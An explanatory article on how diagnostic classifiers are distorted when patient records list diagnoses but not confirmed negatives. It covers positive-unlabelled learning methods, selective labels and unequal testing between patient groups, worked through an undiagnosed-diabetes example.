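# Human judgement and diagnostic classifiers trained on incompletely labelled patient records

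## Why a missing diagnosis is not a negative test

A diagnostic classifier is a program that estimates from a patient's medical record how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Developers build one from past records, each labelled "has the disease" or "does not have the disease". A training program adjusts a formula until its outputs match these labels as closely as possible. The labels usually come from the records themselves, which clinicians keep in order to treat patients. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, note that medical records usually list the diseases a patient has and omit those the patient does not have.

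For example, a 44-year-old bus driver might have type 2 diabetes, a disease in which the body cannot use insulin properly and sugar builds up in the blood. His blood sugar has been high enough for a diagnosis for about three years, but he blames his tiredness on early shifts. In that time he sees his general practitioner (GP) twice, for back pain and for a chest infection, and no one thinks to check his blood sugar at either visit. His record correctly lists his age, his weight, the two visits, some painkillers and a course of antibiotics, but it contains no blood sugar test or diabetes diagnosis.

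Then a research team wants to build a classifier that finds people with undiagnosed diabetes. The team needs labels for several hundred thousand patients, too many charts to read, so it writes a rule. Anyone with a diabetes code, a prescription for a glucose-lowering drug or a blood result in the diabetic range gets a 1, and everyone else gets a 0. The driver gets a 0, so the training program uses his age, weight and two visits as an example of a person without diabetes, which tends to lower the scores of people who resemble him.

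Many people are in his position. In *Global, regional, and national cascades of diabetes care, 2000–2023*, Stafford, Gage and colleagues (2025) estimated that 55.8% of people aged 15 and over with diabetes had a diagnosis in 2023, leaving about 248 million undiagnosed. They could estimate the number undiagnosed because the surveys they used measured blood sugar in samples of the general population. A clinic's records contain no comparable sample, because the clinic mostly tests people someone already had a reason to test.

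### From the disease to the label

Several steps must happen before a person with diabetes is recorded as a 1 in the training file. The patient must notice symptoms, go to a clinic, and see someone who orders a test. The test must then give a result, a clinician must draw a conclusion from it, and someone must enter a code. The driver dropped out at an early step, but a case can be lost at any of them.

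Diabetes often has a long phase without symptoms, as *Long‐Term Health Outcomes in Individuals With Confirmed Versus Unconfirmed Undiagnosed Diabetes* points out, so many people with it have nothing to report. Whether people who feel ill see a doctor depends on their socioeconomic status and how bad their symptoms are, according to Bekker and Davis. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, notes that patients in the United States often use several healthcare organisations and that researchers often cannot link the records. Even a patient diagnosed at one hospital can therefore look undiagnosed or healthy in another's records.

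Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* that someone has to take a blood pressure reading before it can enter a record. Whether anyone does depends mostly on the clinician's view of the patient, but also on how the health system pays its doctors. They report that British incentives produce almost complete blood pressure records for the whole population, while Dutch records are complete only for people with a known chronic disease for which the readings matter. A missing reading therefore means something different in the two countries. Diagnostic tests can also be missing because a doctor who never considers a disease is unlikely to order a test for it, a gap that *What does validation of cases in electronic record databases mean?* describes in British-style coded records. Testing is called selective when it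 depends on symptoms, access to care or a clinician's judgement, so that tested patients differ from untested ones. Testing can also differ between social groups whose members are at equal risk.

Even when the GP orders a reference test, the one clinicians accept as settling whether a patient has the disease, a single result may not be enough to diagnose diabetes. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* lists the American Diabetes Association's criteria, which include an HbA1c (a blood measure of long-term sugar levels) of 6.5% or more, or a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more. The criteria require two abnormal results unless the patient's high blood sugar is already unmistakable. Someone who has one high result and never comes back for a second test has no confirmed diagnosis, but it would be odd to label that person healthy.

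A test result in the diabetic range is recorded as a diagnosis only if a doctor reads it and enters the code. Doctors are more likely to label patients who are definitely ill or definitely well, as Gong, Zulfiqar and colleagues (2022) observe in *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning*. *First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD*, a study of Japanese clinics, describes patients whose results met the criteria for chronic kidney disease but whose records contained no code for it. The code could be missing because the doctor overlooked the results, or because the doctor understood them but never entered it.

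Coding misses cases for reasons that have little to do with medicine. *Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* addresses diagnoses that GPs type as free text, which researchers miss if they count only codes. The first firm diagnosis may be in a specialist's letter that the practice has filed under "letter from specialist", an example from *Optimising Use of Electronic Health Records*. Doctors may leave a stigmatising diagnosis uncoded to keep it out of summaries. Payment also affects coding, and Verheij and colleagues mention depression that doctors code as "low mood". In hospitals, coders typically assign the codes after discharge and for billing, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, and they can leave out conditions or add ones that were only under consideration.

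A coding loss can be repaired, because the diagnosis is written down somewhere and a person or program may find it by reading the notes and letters. Reading them won't uncover the driver's diabetes, because nobody wrote down anything that would reveal it.

Williams calls this "hidden missingness". Unlike a missing weight, a missing diagnosis doesn't show up as a gap in a data table, because researchers normally define "no disease" as the absence of a code, and structured records rarely document that somebody looked for a disease and did not find it. He proposes distinguishing a "strong no", which has good information behind it, from a "weak no", which has little. If a colleague of the driver had a normal HbA1c last month, hers is a strong no and his is a very weak one, but the research team's file records both as 0.

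### Three kinds of training data

The damage this causes depends on what researchers keep when they turn records into a training file. Three arrangements are common.

In the first, the file contains labelled positives (patients whose records confirm the disease) and unlabelled patients, whose records neither confirm the disease nor rule it out. There are no confirmed negatives. Training a classifier on such a file is called positive-unlabelled learning. A list of diagnoses without test results gives data of this kind.

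A file that also includes test results can distinguish patients who tested negative from those who were never tested. Such data are partly labelled: tested patients have a confirmed positive or negative result, and the rest have a blank. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) use a file like this from UK Biobank, a British research database. They treat the breast cancer outcome as observed only for women who had a mammogram.

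In the third arrangement, which affected the driver, the researchers fill every blank with a 0. The table shows what happens to four patients under each arrangement, assuming that the test is accurate and the coding has no errors.

| Patient | Positives and unlabelled patients only | Partly labelled data | Untested patients counted as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes, tested | positive | positive | positive |
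| No diabetes, tested | unlabelled | negative | negative |
| Has diabetes, never tested (the driver) | unlabelled | unlabelled | **negative (wrong)** |
| No diabetes, never tested | unlabelled | unlabelled | negative |

Filling the blanks in existing data is a decision that is hard to undo. Anyone can put partly labelled data into the form shown in the last column by replacing the blanks with zeros, but restoring the blanks requires a separate record of who was tested, which a file of ones and zeros does not contain.

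In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), Chang, Sjoding and Wiens give the usual reasons for treating untested patients as negative. Having clinicians review the charts of a large patient database can cost too much, and a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of people who get tested. They add that many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from definitions based on laboratory tests, which makes an untested patient negative by definition. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes taking such labels at face value as the default approach. Bekker and Davis call the assumption behind this approach the simplest and the most naive.

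Labelling every untested patient 0, for no diabetes, is naive, but the labels can still be accurate enough for many purposes. If 30 out of 1,000 untested patients have diabetes, 97% of the zeros are correct. However, the team in the example wanted to find undiagnosed diabetics, and all 30 of them are labelled wrong.

### Selective labels

Keeping the blanks avoids false zeros but leaves a different problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have returned for his court date. The data therefore contain outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample of all defendants because judges choose whom to release. Medical records have the same problem because they contain test results only for patients whose doctors chose to order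 the test.

Users of a diagnostic model probably want P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a patient has the disease (Y = 1) given what the record contains (X). A model trained only on tested patients instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), in the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). D = 1 means that a human chose the action that makes the outcome visible, here a test. For diabetes, the model estimates the chance of disease in someone with this record whom a doctor thought worth testing.

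Doctors decide whom to test partly from information that isn't in the record. Balachandar and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can see how sick a patient looks or how much pain she is in, neither of which reaches the data. Two people with identical records can differ in the respect that made the doctor test one of them, so disease rates among tested patients may not match those among untested patients with the same records. Without outside information or assumptions, they write, it is possible that all the untested patients have the disease or that none do. The gap also affects anyone checking a finished model because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for the check come from the decisions that the model is supposed to improve.

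Unlike the missing labels in bail decisions, most of those in medicine could still be collected, at a price. A blood test this afternoon would show that the driver has diabetes, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways of being wrong

A classifier normally gives each patient a score, which is higher for patients the model estimates are more likely to have the disease. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the clinic acts. If the driver scores 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, he is invited for a blood test when the threshold is 0.10 but not when it is 0.20. Sometimes the threshold depends on the budget. Chang and colleagues describe clinicians who take as many of the highest-scoring patients as their resources allow.

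A classifier can make two kinds of error. A missed case is a patient with the disease whose score falls below the threshold. For the driver, that could mean more years of untreated diabetes, with a growing risk of kidney disease, foot ulcers, amputation, loss of vision and heart disease. Stafford and colleagues stress that treatment and lifestyle changes can prevent these complications, so the delay does harm. A false alarm is a patient without the disease whose score falls above the threshold. In diabetes, it leads to a blood test, perhaps a second one, a week of worry and some laboratory time. False alarms do much more harm when the next step after a high score is a biopsy.

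Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The right setting depends on how bad each error is for the patient, which is a medical and partly moral question that can't be settled from a training file. Wrong labels make the choice harder. If the classifier gives the driver a high score, it is correct, but anyone who checks that score against the team's file will count it as a false alarm.

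### What the clinician does with the output

A clinic can use the same score for decision support or autonomously. In decision support, a clinician weighs the model's output with other information and makes the decision. The driver's GP sees the 0.12, asks whether he has been thirsty lately, learns about his tiredness, and decides whether to order an HbA1c. In autonomous use, the model's output determines the decision without a clinician reviewing the case. Software either sends the driver the invitation or leaves him off the list.

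Sign-off falls between decision support and autonomous use. The system proposes an action for each patient, and a clinician has to approve or reject it before it takes effect. A clinician makes the final decision in decision support too, but there a GP has to reach her own conclusion, while a GP who signs off can accept the system's with one click. A single product can also mix these arrangements. If clinicians review every patient above the threshold and nobody reviews those below it, the system is used for decision support or sign-off at high scores and autonomously at low scores, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

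The assurance that "a human is involved" is incomplete unless it specifies the stage. A person may order the test, which determines who will have a label, read charts or confirm diagnoses before training begins, or review the classifier's output for a new patient. People at each stage can correct different errors. A careful labeller could recover the diagnosis in the specialist's letter, but would find no diagnosis in the driver's chart. A reviewer might notice that the driver looks unwell and distrust a low score, but could not change what the classifier learned from thousands of earlier patients like him. To replace his 0 with the right label, someone has to order a blood test.

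## How a classifier learns from positive and unlabelled records

The simplest way to do positive-unlabelled learning is to train an ordinary classifier to predict who has a label, then infer from its predictions who has the disease. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how to make that inference. The problem it addressed came from molecular biology, where specialised databases list the proteins that belong to a class, but nobody keeps a list of the proteins that don't.

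### From the chance of a label to the chance of disease

Let x be what the record contains about a patient, such as age, weight and visits. Let y = 1 if the patient has the disease and y = 0 if not. Let s = 1 if the patient is labelled and s = 0 if not. The file contains x and s for every patient, but y only for labelled patients. A classifier trained with s as its target produces a score g(x), which estimates P(s = 1 | x), the chance that a patient with record x is labelled. The diabetes team trained this kind of classifier when it filled the blanks with zeros, but it mistakenly read g(x) as the chance of diabetes.

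Two conditions connect g(x) to the disease. First, people without the disease must never get a label. Second, everyone with the disease must have the same chance c of getting one, whatever else their record contains. The second condition is the constant-labelling assumption, known in the literature as "selected completely at random".

P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c

*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) expresses the same assumption through the features, which must have the same distribution in labelled and unlabelled people with the disease. In the diabetes example, the bus driver who saw his GP twice in three years would have to be as likely to get a diagnosis as a diabetic pensioner who has blood taken every month. That is hard to believe, and in practice labelling does vary between patients, but the assumption makes the mathematics very short. To have a label, a patient must have the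 disease and someone must then record it:

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = P(y = 1 | x) × c

Dividing by c gives Elkan and Noto's lemma:

P(y = 1 | x) = g(x) / c

The value of c depends on the disease. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared patients' records with blood tests that UK Biobank ran on participants at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had wanted one. The condition was already on record for 81% of people whose results were in the disease range for diabetes, 68% for chronic kidney disease and 38% for anaemia (a shortage of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood). A c of 0.4 is therefore realistic for anaemia. If a patient's g(x) is 0.2, the lemma gives a disease probability of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Of 1,000 patients with the same record contents, 500 would have anaemia and 200 of those would be labelled.

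Dividing every score by the same number leaves the patients in the same order. A clinic that can afford 50 blood tests and gives them to the 50 highest-scoring patients will choose the same people with or without the correction.

The correction matters when the clinic treats the score as a probability of anaemia. Suppose the clinic wants to act on any probability above 0.5. No correct g(x) can reach 0.5, because even a patient who is certain to have anaemia has only a 0.4 chance of being labelled. The clinic can divide the scores by c or, as Bekker and Davis point out, multiply the threshold by c and act on any g(x) above 0.2.

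All this requires g(x) to be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the patients who score 0.2 have a label. Elkan and Noto note that logistic regression, a standard statistical model, usually gives calibrated scores. Several other common methods do not, so their scores need adjusting before they are divided by c.

### The risk of a patient who has no label

The 0.5 is the risk for everyone with that record, including people already diagnosed. Case finding concerns only people without a diagnosis, whose risk is lower. Removing the 200 labelled patients from the group of 1,000 leaves 800, of whom 300 (37.5%) have anaemia.

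Elkan and Noto call this probability w(x). It is the chance of having the disease without a label, divided by the chance of having no label:

w(x) = P(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = (1 − c) × P(y = 1 | x) / (1 − g(x))

Replacing P(y = 1 | x) with g(x) / c gives a formula that needs only the score and c:

w(x) = ((1 − c) / c) × g(x) / (1 − g(x))

With c = 0.4 and g(x) = 0.2, w(x) is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which matches the head count. Since w(x) rises whenever g(x) rises, the order of the unlabelled patients again stays the same, but the threshold for a risk of 0.5 moves to a g(x) of 0.25. A clinic that kept using 0.2 would invite some people whose risk was 37.5%, believing it to be 50%.

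The weights can also be used to train a second classifier. The new training file lists each labelled patient once, as a positive with weight 1, and each unlabelled patient twice, as a positive with weight w(x) and as a negative with weight 1 − w(x). An unlabelled patient from the example therefore counts as 0.375 of a case and 0.625 of a non-case. Adding up the positive weights and dividing by the number of patients also estimates prevalence, which in the example is (200 + 800 × 0.375) / 1,000, or 50%.

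Elkan and Noto tested both methods, rescaling the scores and reweighting the records, on protein data. They could check the results because they had already gone through the 4,906 unlabelled records by hand and found 348 positives. Both methods did better than the best earlier one, which set different penalties for errors on positive and unlabelled records.

### Estimating the labelling probability

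All of these formulas require c, which the file does not contain. If 4% of patients have a label for anaemia, it could be that 4% have the disease and doctors record every case, that 10% have it and doctors record 40% of cases, or that 40% have it and doctors record 10% of cases. Bekker and Davis explain that it is impossible to tell a rare disease from a badly recorded one using positive and unlabelled data alone, so estimating c or prevalence requires a further assumption.

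To compute Elkan and Noto's estimate of c, the team sets aside part of the file, trains the classifier on the rest, and averages g(x) over the labelled positives in the part it set aside. Elkan and Noto argue that these patients certainly have the disease, so their chance of a label, and hence their score, should be c.

The argument has a gap. By the lemma, g(x) equals c times P(y = 1 | x), so it equals c only if everyone with that record has the disease. A labelled patient certainly has the disease, but other people with the same age, weight and visits may not. The average therefore estimates c times the average probability of disease for records like those of the labelled patients.

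Suppose every labelled patient resembles the one in the example and scores 0.2. The average is then 0.2, so the team concludes that c is 0.2, when it is really 0.4. The predicted risk becomes 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. For the unlabelled patients, w(x) becomes 4 × 0.25, which is also 1. The team would tell all 800 that they certainly have anaemia, although 500 don't. The team couldn't detect the error from the file, because the scores are perfectly accurate estimates of each patient's chance of having a label.

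*Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) reports that the method underestimates c, and so overestimates prevalence, when the two classes overlap. The error is always in this direction if the scores are accurate. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) calls the absence of overlap a strong assumption. Elkan and Noto estimated c accurately on artificial data, getting 0.1928 from 20 labelled points when the true value was 0.2, presumably because few negatives lay close to the positives.

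An alternative is to take the highest score in the set-aside data instead of the average. This needs only one kind of patient for whom the disease is certain, a much weaker requirement, but the estimate then depends on a single score that may be high by chance. Such patients are also hard to find in medical records. A blood result in the diabetic range makes diabetes nearly certain, but the diabetes team's rule labels everyone who has one. If the classifier's inputs include that result, those patients score close to 1 and the team will conclude that doctors record every case. If they don't, the other inputs may not make diabetes certain for any patient.

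Outside information is a better source where a team can get it. Testing a random sample of the same population gives the prevalence, and c is the labelled share divided by the prevalence. If 4% of patients are labelled and 10% are ill, c is 0.4. Clinicians can help too. For a diagnosis task, *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015) describes asking physicians a few questions about each patient during their normal work, and shows that a small number of answers is enough to estimate how a noisy label relates to the true condition.

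### Counting errors without any negatives

Elkan and Noto's lemma corrects a classifier trained on the wrong target. Other methods train the classifier to predict the disease directly by changing the quantity that training minimises. This is normally the risk, which is the average loss across patients. A patient's loss is a penalty for how badly the score fits the correct label. The labelled positives can be used to estimate the average loss for people with the disease, but the file doesn't identify anyone without the disease from whom to estimate the rest.

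It is possible to get the missing part by subtraction. A random sample of the population contains people with the disease, in a proportion equal to the prevalence π, and people without it. Treat everyone in the sample as negative and add up the loss. Then remove the part that comes from people with the disease, which the labelled positives reveal, and what remains is the loss on people without it. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, give the general formula, here in a simpler notation:

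R = π × R(P, 1) + [R(U, 0) − π × R(P, 0)]

R(P, 1) is the average loss on the labelled positives when their labels are treated as 1. R(P, 0) is the average loss on the same patients when their labels are treated as 0, and R(U, 0) is the average loss on the unlabelled sample when all labels are treated as 0. The bracketed term stands in for the loss on people without the disease. The estimate is unbiased (right on average) provided that π is correct and the labelled positives are typical of everyone with the disease.

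For example, suppose every error counts as 1 and 10% of the population has the disease. A classifier flags 80% of the labelled positives and 15% of a random sample. Then R(P, 1) is 0.2, R(P, 0) is 0.8 and R(U, 0) is 0.15, so the risk is 0.02 + (0.15 − 0.08) = 0.09. This calculation doesn't require identifying any healthy people. Counting the errors directly gives the same result. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and the classifier misses 20 of them. It flags 150 people, 80 of them correctly, so there are 70 false alarms and 90 errors in total.

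An early method, from *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014), uses ordinary training to separate positive from unlabelled examples, with different penalties for the two kinds of error. It works only if the loss for calling a patient positive and the loss for calling the same patient negative always add up to the same total. Convex losses, which are much easier to minimise because training cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest, don't have this property. In a test on handwritten digits where 90% of the unlabelled examples were positive, a common convex loss produced a classifier that called everything positive. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) solved this by using different losses for positive and unlabelled examples, and matched the accuracy of the earlier method with far less computation.

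These methods need π, and a wrong value does more damage when the disease is rare. Du Plessis and colleagues worked out the damage for their 2014 version. If the true prevalence is π and the team uses an estimate π̂, training balances missed cases against false alarms as if the prevalence were

(2π̂ − π) / (2π̂ − 2π + 1)

Suppose the true prevalence is 10% and the team mistakenly halves c, as in the anaemia example, which doubles its prevalence estimate to 20%. The formula then gives 25%, and the classifier will flag too many people. If the team instead guesses 5%, the formula gives zero. Missed cases then carry no weight in training, and the best classifier by that standard flags nobody. A rough guess would be good enough for a condition that affects most of the population, but few diagnostic problems involve such common conditions.

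### Why the error count can fall below zero

The subtraction can make the estimated risk negative when the model is very flexible, as a neural network is. Such a model can memorise which patients have labels, giving each labelled positive a very high score and everyone in the unlabelled sample a very low one. In the example with 10% prevalence, R(P, 1) and R(U, 0) are then both 0 while R(P, 0) is 1, so the estimated risk is 0 + (0 − 0.1), an error rate of minus 10%. The true error rate on new patients could still be very high. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can keep falling indefinitely as training continues.

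Kiryo and colleagues showed this by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. On new images, the network at first did better than a comparison network trained on 100 positives and 50 confirmed negatives, but ended up worse.

Their remedy uses the fact that the bracket represents an average loss on real people, which cannot be negative. They replace it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

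R = π × R(P, 1) + max{0, R(U, 0) − π × R(P, 0)}

The program computes the bracket on small batches of data. When the value falls too far below zero, the program takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorising. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. In the digit experiment, the non-negative version had the lowest final error on new images, below that of the network trained with confirmed negatives. The method still takes π as given, so it limits memorising but does not correct a bad estimate of prevalence.

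### Picking likely negatives first

Two-step methods avoid most of this arithmetic. They first identify unlabelled patients who very probably don't have the disease, then train a classifier on the labelled positives and these likely negatives, often using the remaining unlabelled patients as well. Bekker and Davis list more than a dozen ways to find the likely negatives, many of them from document classification.

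In the best-known one, the "spy" method, the team hides some labelled positives among the unlabelled examples and checks their scores. Liu, Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2002 in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*. With diabetes records, the team would remove the labels from 10% of its confirmed diabetics and mix them into the unlabelled patients. It would then train a classifier that starts by treating the whole mixture as negative, and look up the scores of the hidden diabetics, the spies. If nearly all of them score above 0.05, an unlabelled patient who scores 0.01 probably doesn't have diabetes and joins the likely negatives. Liu and colleagues let a small share of the spies fall below the cut-off, because one oddly written document could otherwise lower the cut-off to nearly zero. The team then restores the spies' labels and begins the final training. Likely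 negatives can still be reclassified as positive during that training, so an early mistake isn't necessarily permanent.

Liu and colleagues tested the spy method on 30 sets of documents. They measured performance with the F score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the positives and most of what it flags is positive. When about 18% of the mixed documents were hidden positives, the spy method averaged 77, while a simple classifier that treated all the mixed documents as negative averaged 44. When hidden positives made up only about 5% and labelled positives were plentiful, the averages were 74 and 72. Treating unlabelled examples as negative can therefore do little harm when few of them are positive, at least with a classifier that tolerates some wrong labels.

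The spy method depends on people with the disease having different records from people without it. According to Bekker and Davis, two-step methods are the better choice when the classes are very clearly separated, and in that case they also cope better with departures from constant labelling. Methods that use c or π are likely to do better if the classes are separable but close together. Newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball use different words, but a middle-aged man with undiagnosed diabetes and one without it can have identical records. The driver could easily score below nearly all the spies, because the spies come from diagnosed patients, and he would then begin the final training as a likely negative.

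### One sample or two

A team can assemble positive and unlabelled patients in two ways, which require different formulas. In the one-sample setting, the team takes a single group of patients, such as everyone registered at a set of clinics, and divides it into those with a label and those without. In the two-sample setting, the team collects the positives from a source such as a disease register, then separately draws a random sample of the whole population and treats everyone in it as unlabelled, whether or not they have the disease.

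The share of people with the disease among the unlabelled patients is π in the two-sample setting, since they are a random sample of the population. In the one-sample setting it is lower, because the labelled positives have been taken out. Of 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 10% and a c of 0.4, 100 have the disease and 40 of them have a label. That leaves 960 unlabelled patients, 60 of whom have the disease, or 6.25%. In general the share is

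(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ)

Researchers can mix the two designs without noticing. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* gives the example of a medical study that compares diagnosed patients with supposedly healthy controls, some of whom have the disease but no diagnosis. The controls may come from a separate sample, but if the researchers first exclude everyone with a diagnosis, the share of cases among the remaining controls falls, as in the one-sample setting.

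The difference also affects whether a team can estimate prevalence from the share of patients with a label. In one sample, 4% of patients have a label, and dividing that share by c gives the prevalence. With two samples, the ratio of labelled to unlabelled patients depends only on how many of each the team chose to collect. Elkan and Noto therefore limit their estimate of prevalence to the one-sample setting.

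The subtraction formula of du Plessis, Kiryo and their colleagues has the opposite limitation, because it requires a random sample of the population. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 80% of people with the disease and raised 70 false alarms per 1,000 people. Once the labelled patients are removed, 960 remain in the pool, and the classifier flags 48 with the disease and 70 without it, or 12.3% of the pool. Putting 0.123 into the formula in place of 0.15 gives a risk of about 0.063, but the true risk is 0.09. The estimate is too low because the formula subtracts the loss on 100 people with the disease, when only 60 of them were in the pool.

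Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many published comparisons contained this mistake, and derived a corrected formula for one-sample data. An equivalent fix is to put the labelled positives back into the unlabelled pool whenever the program computes R(U, 0). The classifier flags 32 of the 40 patients put back, which brings the total flagged back to 150 out of 1,000 and the risk back to 0.09.

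## How selective testing leads to wrong scores for untested patients

Elkan and Noto's formula divides every patient's score by the same labelling probability, c. The result is wrong if doctors find most of the cases in one group of patients and few in another. For example, group A could be 1,000 people who often see a GP, and group B 1,000 who, like the bus driver, seldom do. Each group includes 100 people with diabetes. Doctors have recorded 80 of the cases in group A but only 20 in group B.

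The research team knows from a survey that doctors record half of all cases, so it sets c to 0.5, which is correct for the 2,000 patients as a whole. The classifier can distinguish the groups by their visits, and it correctly learns that 8% of group A and 2% of group B have a label. Dividing by 0.5 gives a 16% risk of diabetes in group A and 4% in group B, although the true risk is 10% in both.

Case finding depends on the risk among unlabelled patients, where the error is worse. With a c of 0.5, the formula for their risk reduces to g(x) / (1 − g(x)), which gives 8.7% for group A and 2.0% for group B. The true rates are 2.2% for group A (20 of 920 unlabelled patients have diabetes) and 8.2% for group B (80 of 980).

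| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with diabetes | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 80 | 20 |
| Estimated risk, all patients | 16% | 4% |
| True risk, all patients | 10% | 10% |
| Estimated risk, unlabelled patients | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| True risk, unlabelled patients | **2.2%** | **8.2%** |

If the clinic has 100 blood tests to offer, it will offer them all to group A and expect to find about nine cases. It will find about two, when the same tests in group B would have found eight. Checking the total would not reveal the error, because the estimates correctly imply 100 undiagnosed cases. But they place 80 of those cases in group A, when 80 are in group B.

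The ranking would also be wrong if doctors had recorded 55 cases in one group and 45 in the other. When two groups have the same true risk, each extra case that doctors record in one group raises that group's scores and leaves one fewer case to find there.

The error occurs only if the classifier can distinguish the two groups. If nothing in the records separated group A from group B, everyone would have the same 5% chance of a label, and dividing by 0.5 would give the correct 10%. But records list visits, prescriptions and earlier tests, which show fairly clearly who sees doctors often.

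### When unequal testing distorts the ranking

Chang and colleagues analysed this problem for models that count untested patients as negative, and they distinguish two kinds of inequality. Disparate censorship means that doctors test two groups at different overall rates. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. If r is a patient's risk and t = 1 means that the patient had a test, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

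∫ max(0, P₀(t = 1 | r) − P₁(t = 1 | r)) dr > 0

The integral adds up the testing gaps only at levels of risk where group 0 is tested more than the other group. Each group can therefore be undertested relative to the other, one at low risk and the other at high risk.

Disparate censorship can be medically appropriate, as when doctors test pensioners more than students because more pensioners are ill. Undertesting can also occur when testing rates are equal. If one group has twice the risk of another and doctors test 30% of each, they are probably leaving some people in the first group untested whom they would have tested had they belonged to the second. Undertesting misses no cases if all the omitted tests would have been negative.

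The harm they studied is a performance gap, in which the classifier ranks patients less accurately in one group than in another. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means the classifier tends to score patients without the disease above those with it. They also used a cross-group version, which compares a patient with the disease from one group with a patient without it from the other.

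Unequal testing creates a gap in model performance only if the groups differ in their mix of features or in the risk that the same features carry. Otherwise, the model cannot distinguish the groups and works equally well or badly for both, even when one is undertested. Chang and colleagues think groups this similar are unlikely in practice.

In the next setting, the same features carry the same risk in both groups, but risky features, such as high blood pressure, are more common in one group. The analysis assumes that everyone above a certain risk score has the disease. Doctors test everyone above a threshold, which can differ between the groups, and a small random share of the rest. With enough data, there is no gap if the undertested group has the lower risk.

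This happens because doctors test one group and mostly skip the other among patients who score between the two thresholds. As scores rise through this range, the high-risk group makes up a growing share of patients. If doctors mostly skip the low-risk group, they miss a smaller share of cases as risk rises, so higher-risk patients still get more labels and the ranking stays correct. If they mostly skip the high-risk group, they miss a larger share of cases as risk rises, and the ranking becomes wrong.

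The remaining setting covers diseases that look different in different groups, such as heart attacks, which can cause different symptoms in women and men. A model that knows each patient's group will show no gap, again with enough data, if the testing rule is "parallel" to the disease within each group, meaning that doctors give each feature the same relative weight as it has in causing the disease. They may still require a higher total before ordering a test. A doctor who tests women for heart disease only when they have symptoms typical of men breaks this condition. In both settings, the ranking is safe as long as the chance of missing a case never rises with the patient's risk.

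Chang and colleagues checked these results in simulations with ten features and 2,000 training patients. When doctors missed no cases, the AUC was 0.983 in the low-risk group and 0.990 in the high-risk group. They then raised the testing threshold for the high-risk group only. At the strictest threshold, the AUCs fell to 0.850 and 0.900, and the gap in cross-group ranking grew from 0.039 to 0.166. The low-risk group's AUC fell further even though doctors had found all of that group's cases, probably because the model was not given group membership and the low-risk group's cases resembled high-risk patients whose labels were false zeros. When the simulated doctors undertested the low-risk group instead, the AUC gap never exceeded about 0.01.

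To simulate a disease that looks different in the two groups, the researchers changed how two of the ten features affected risk in the undertested group. With moderate undertesting, turning the disease boundary by 90 degrees in those features raised the AUC gap from 0.004 with parallel boundaries to 0.087. When undertesting was severe, at the strictest threshold, the gap was 0.143 even with parallel boundaries, presumably because so few labelled cases were left to learn from.

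These conditions keep the ranking of all patients correct, but case finding needs a correct ranking of the unlabelled patients. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in a high-risk group have diabetes and doctors have recorded 180 of them, while in a low-risk group of the same size 50 have it and doctors have recorded 20. Doctors miss fewer cases where the risk is higher, as the conditions require, and a model trained on the labels correctly ranks the high-risk group first. But only 2.4% of the unlabelled patients in that group have diabetes, compared with 3.1% in the low-risk group. A clinic looking for undiagnosed cases should therefore start with the low-risk group, because doctors have already found most of the cases in the high-risk one.

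### Unequal testing in hospital records

Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital that many developers use to train medical models. They compared about 338,000 admissions of White patients with about 80,000 admissions of Black patients. Doctors ordered seven of nine common tests significantly less often for Black patients. For example, they ordered a complete blood count in 73.7% of White patients' admissions and 68.2% of Black patients', and blood cultures in 15.2% and 13.0%. The rates for the other two tests, troponin T (for heart damage) and d-dimer (for suspected clots), did not differ significantly.

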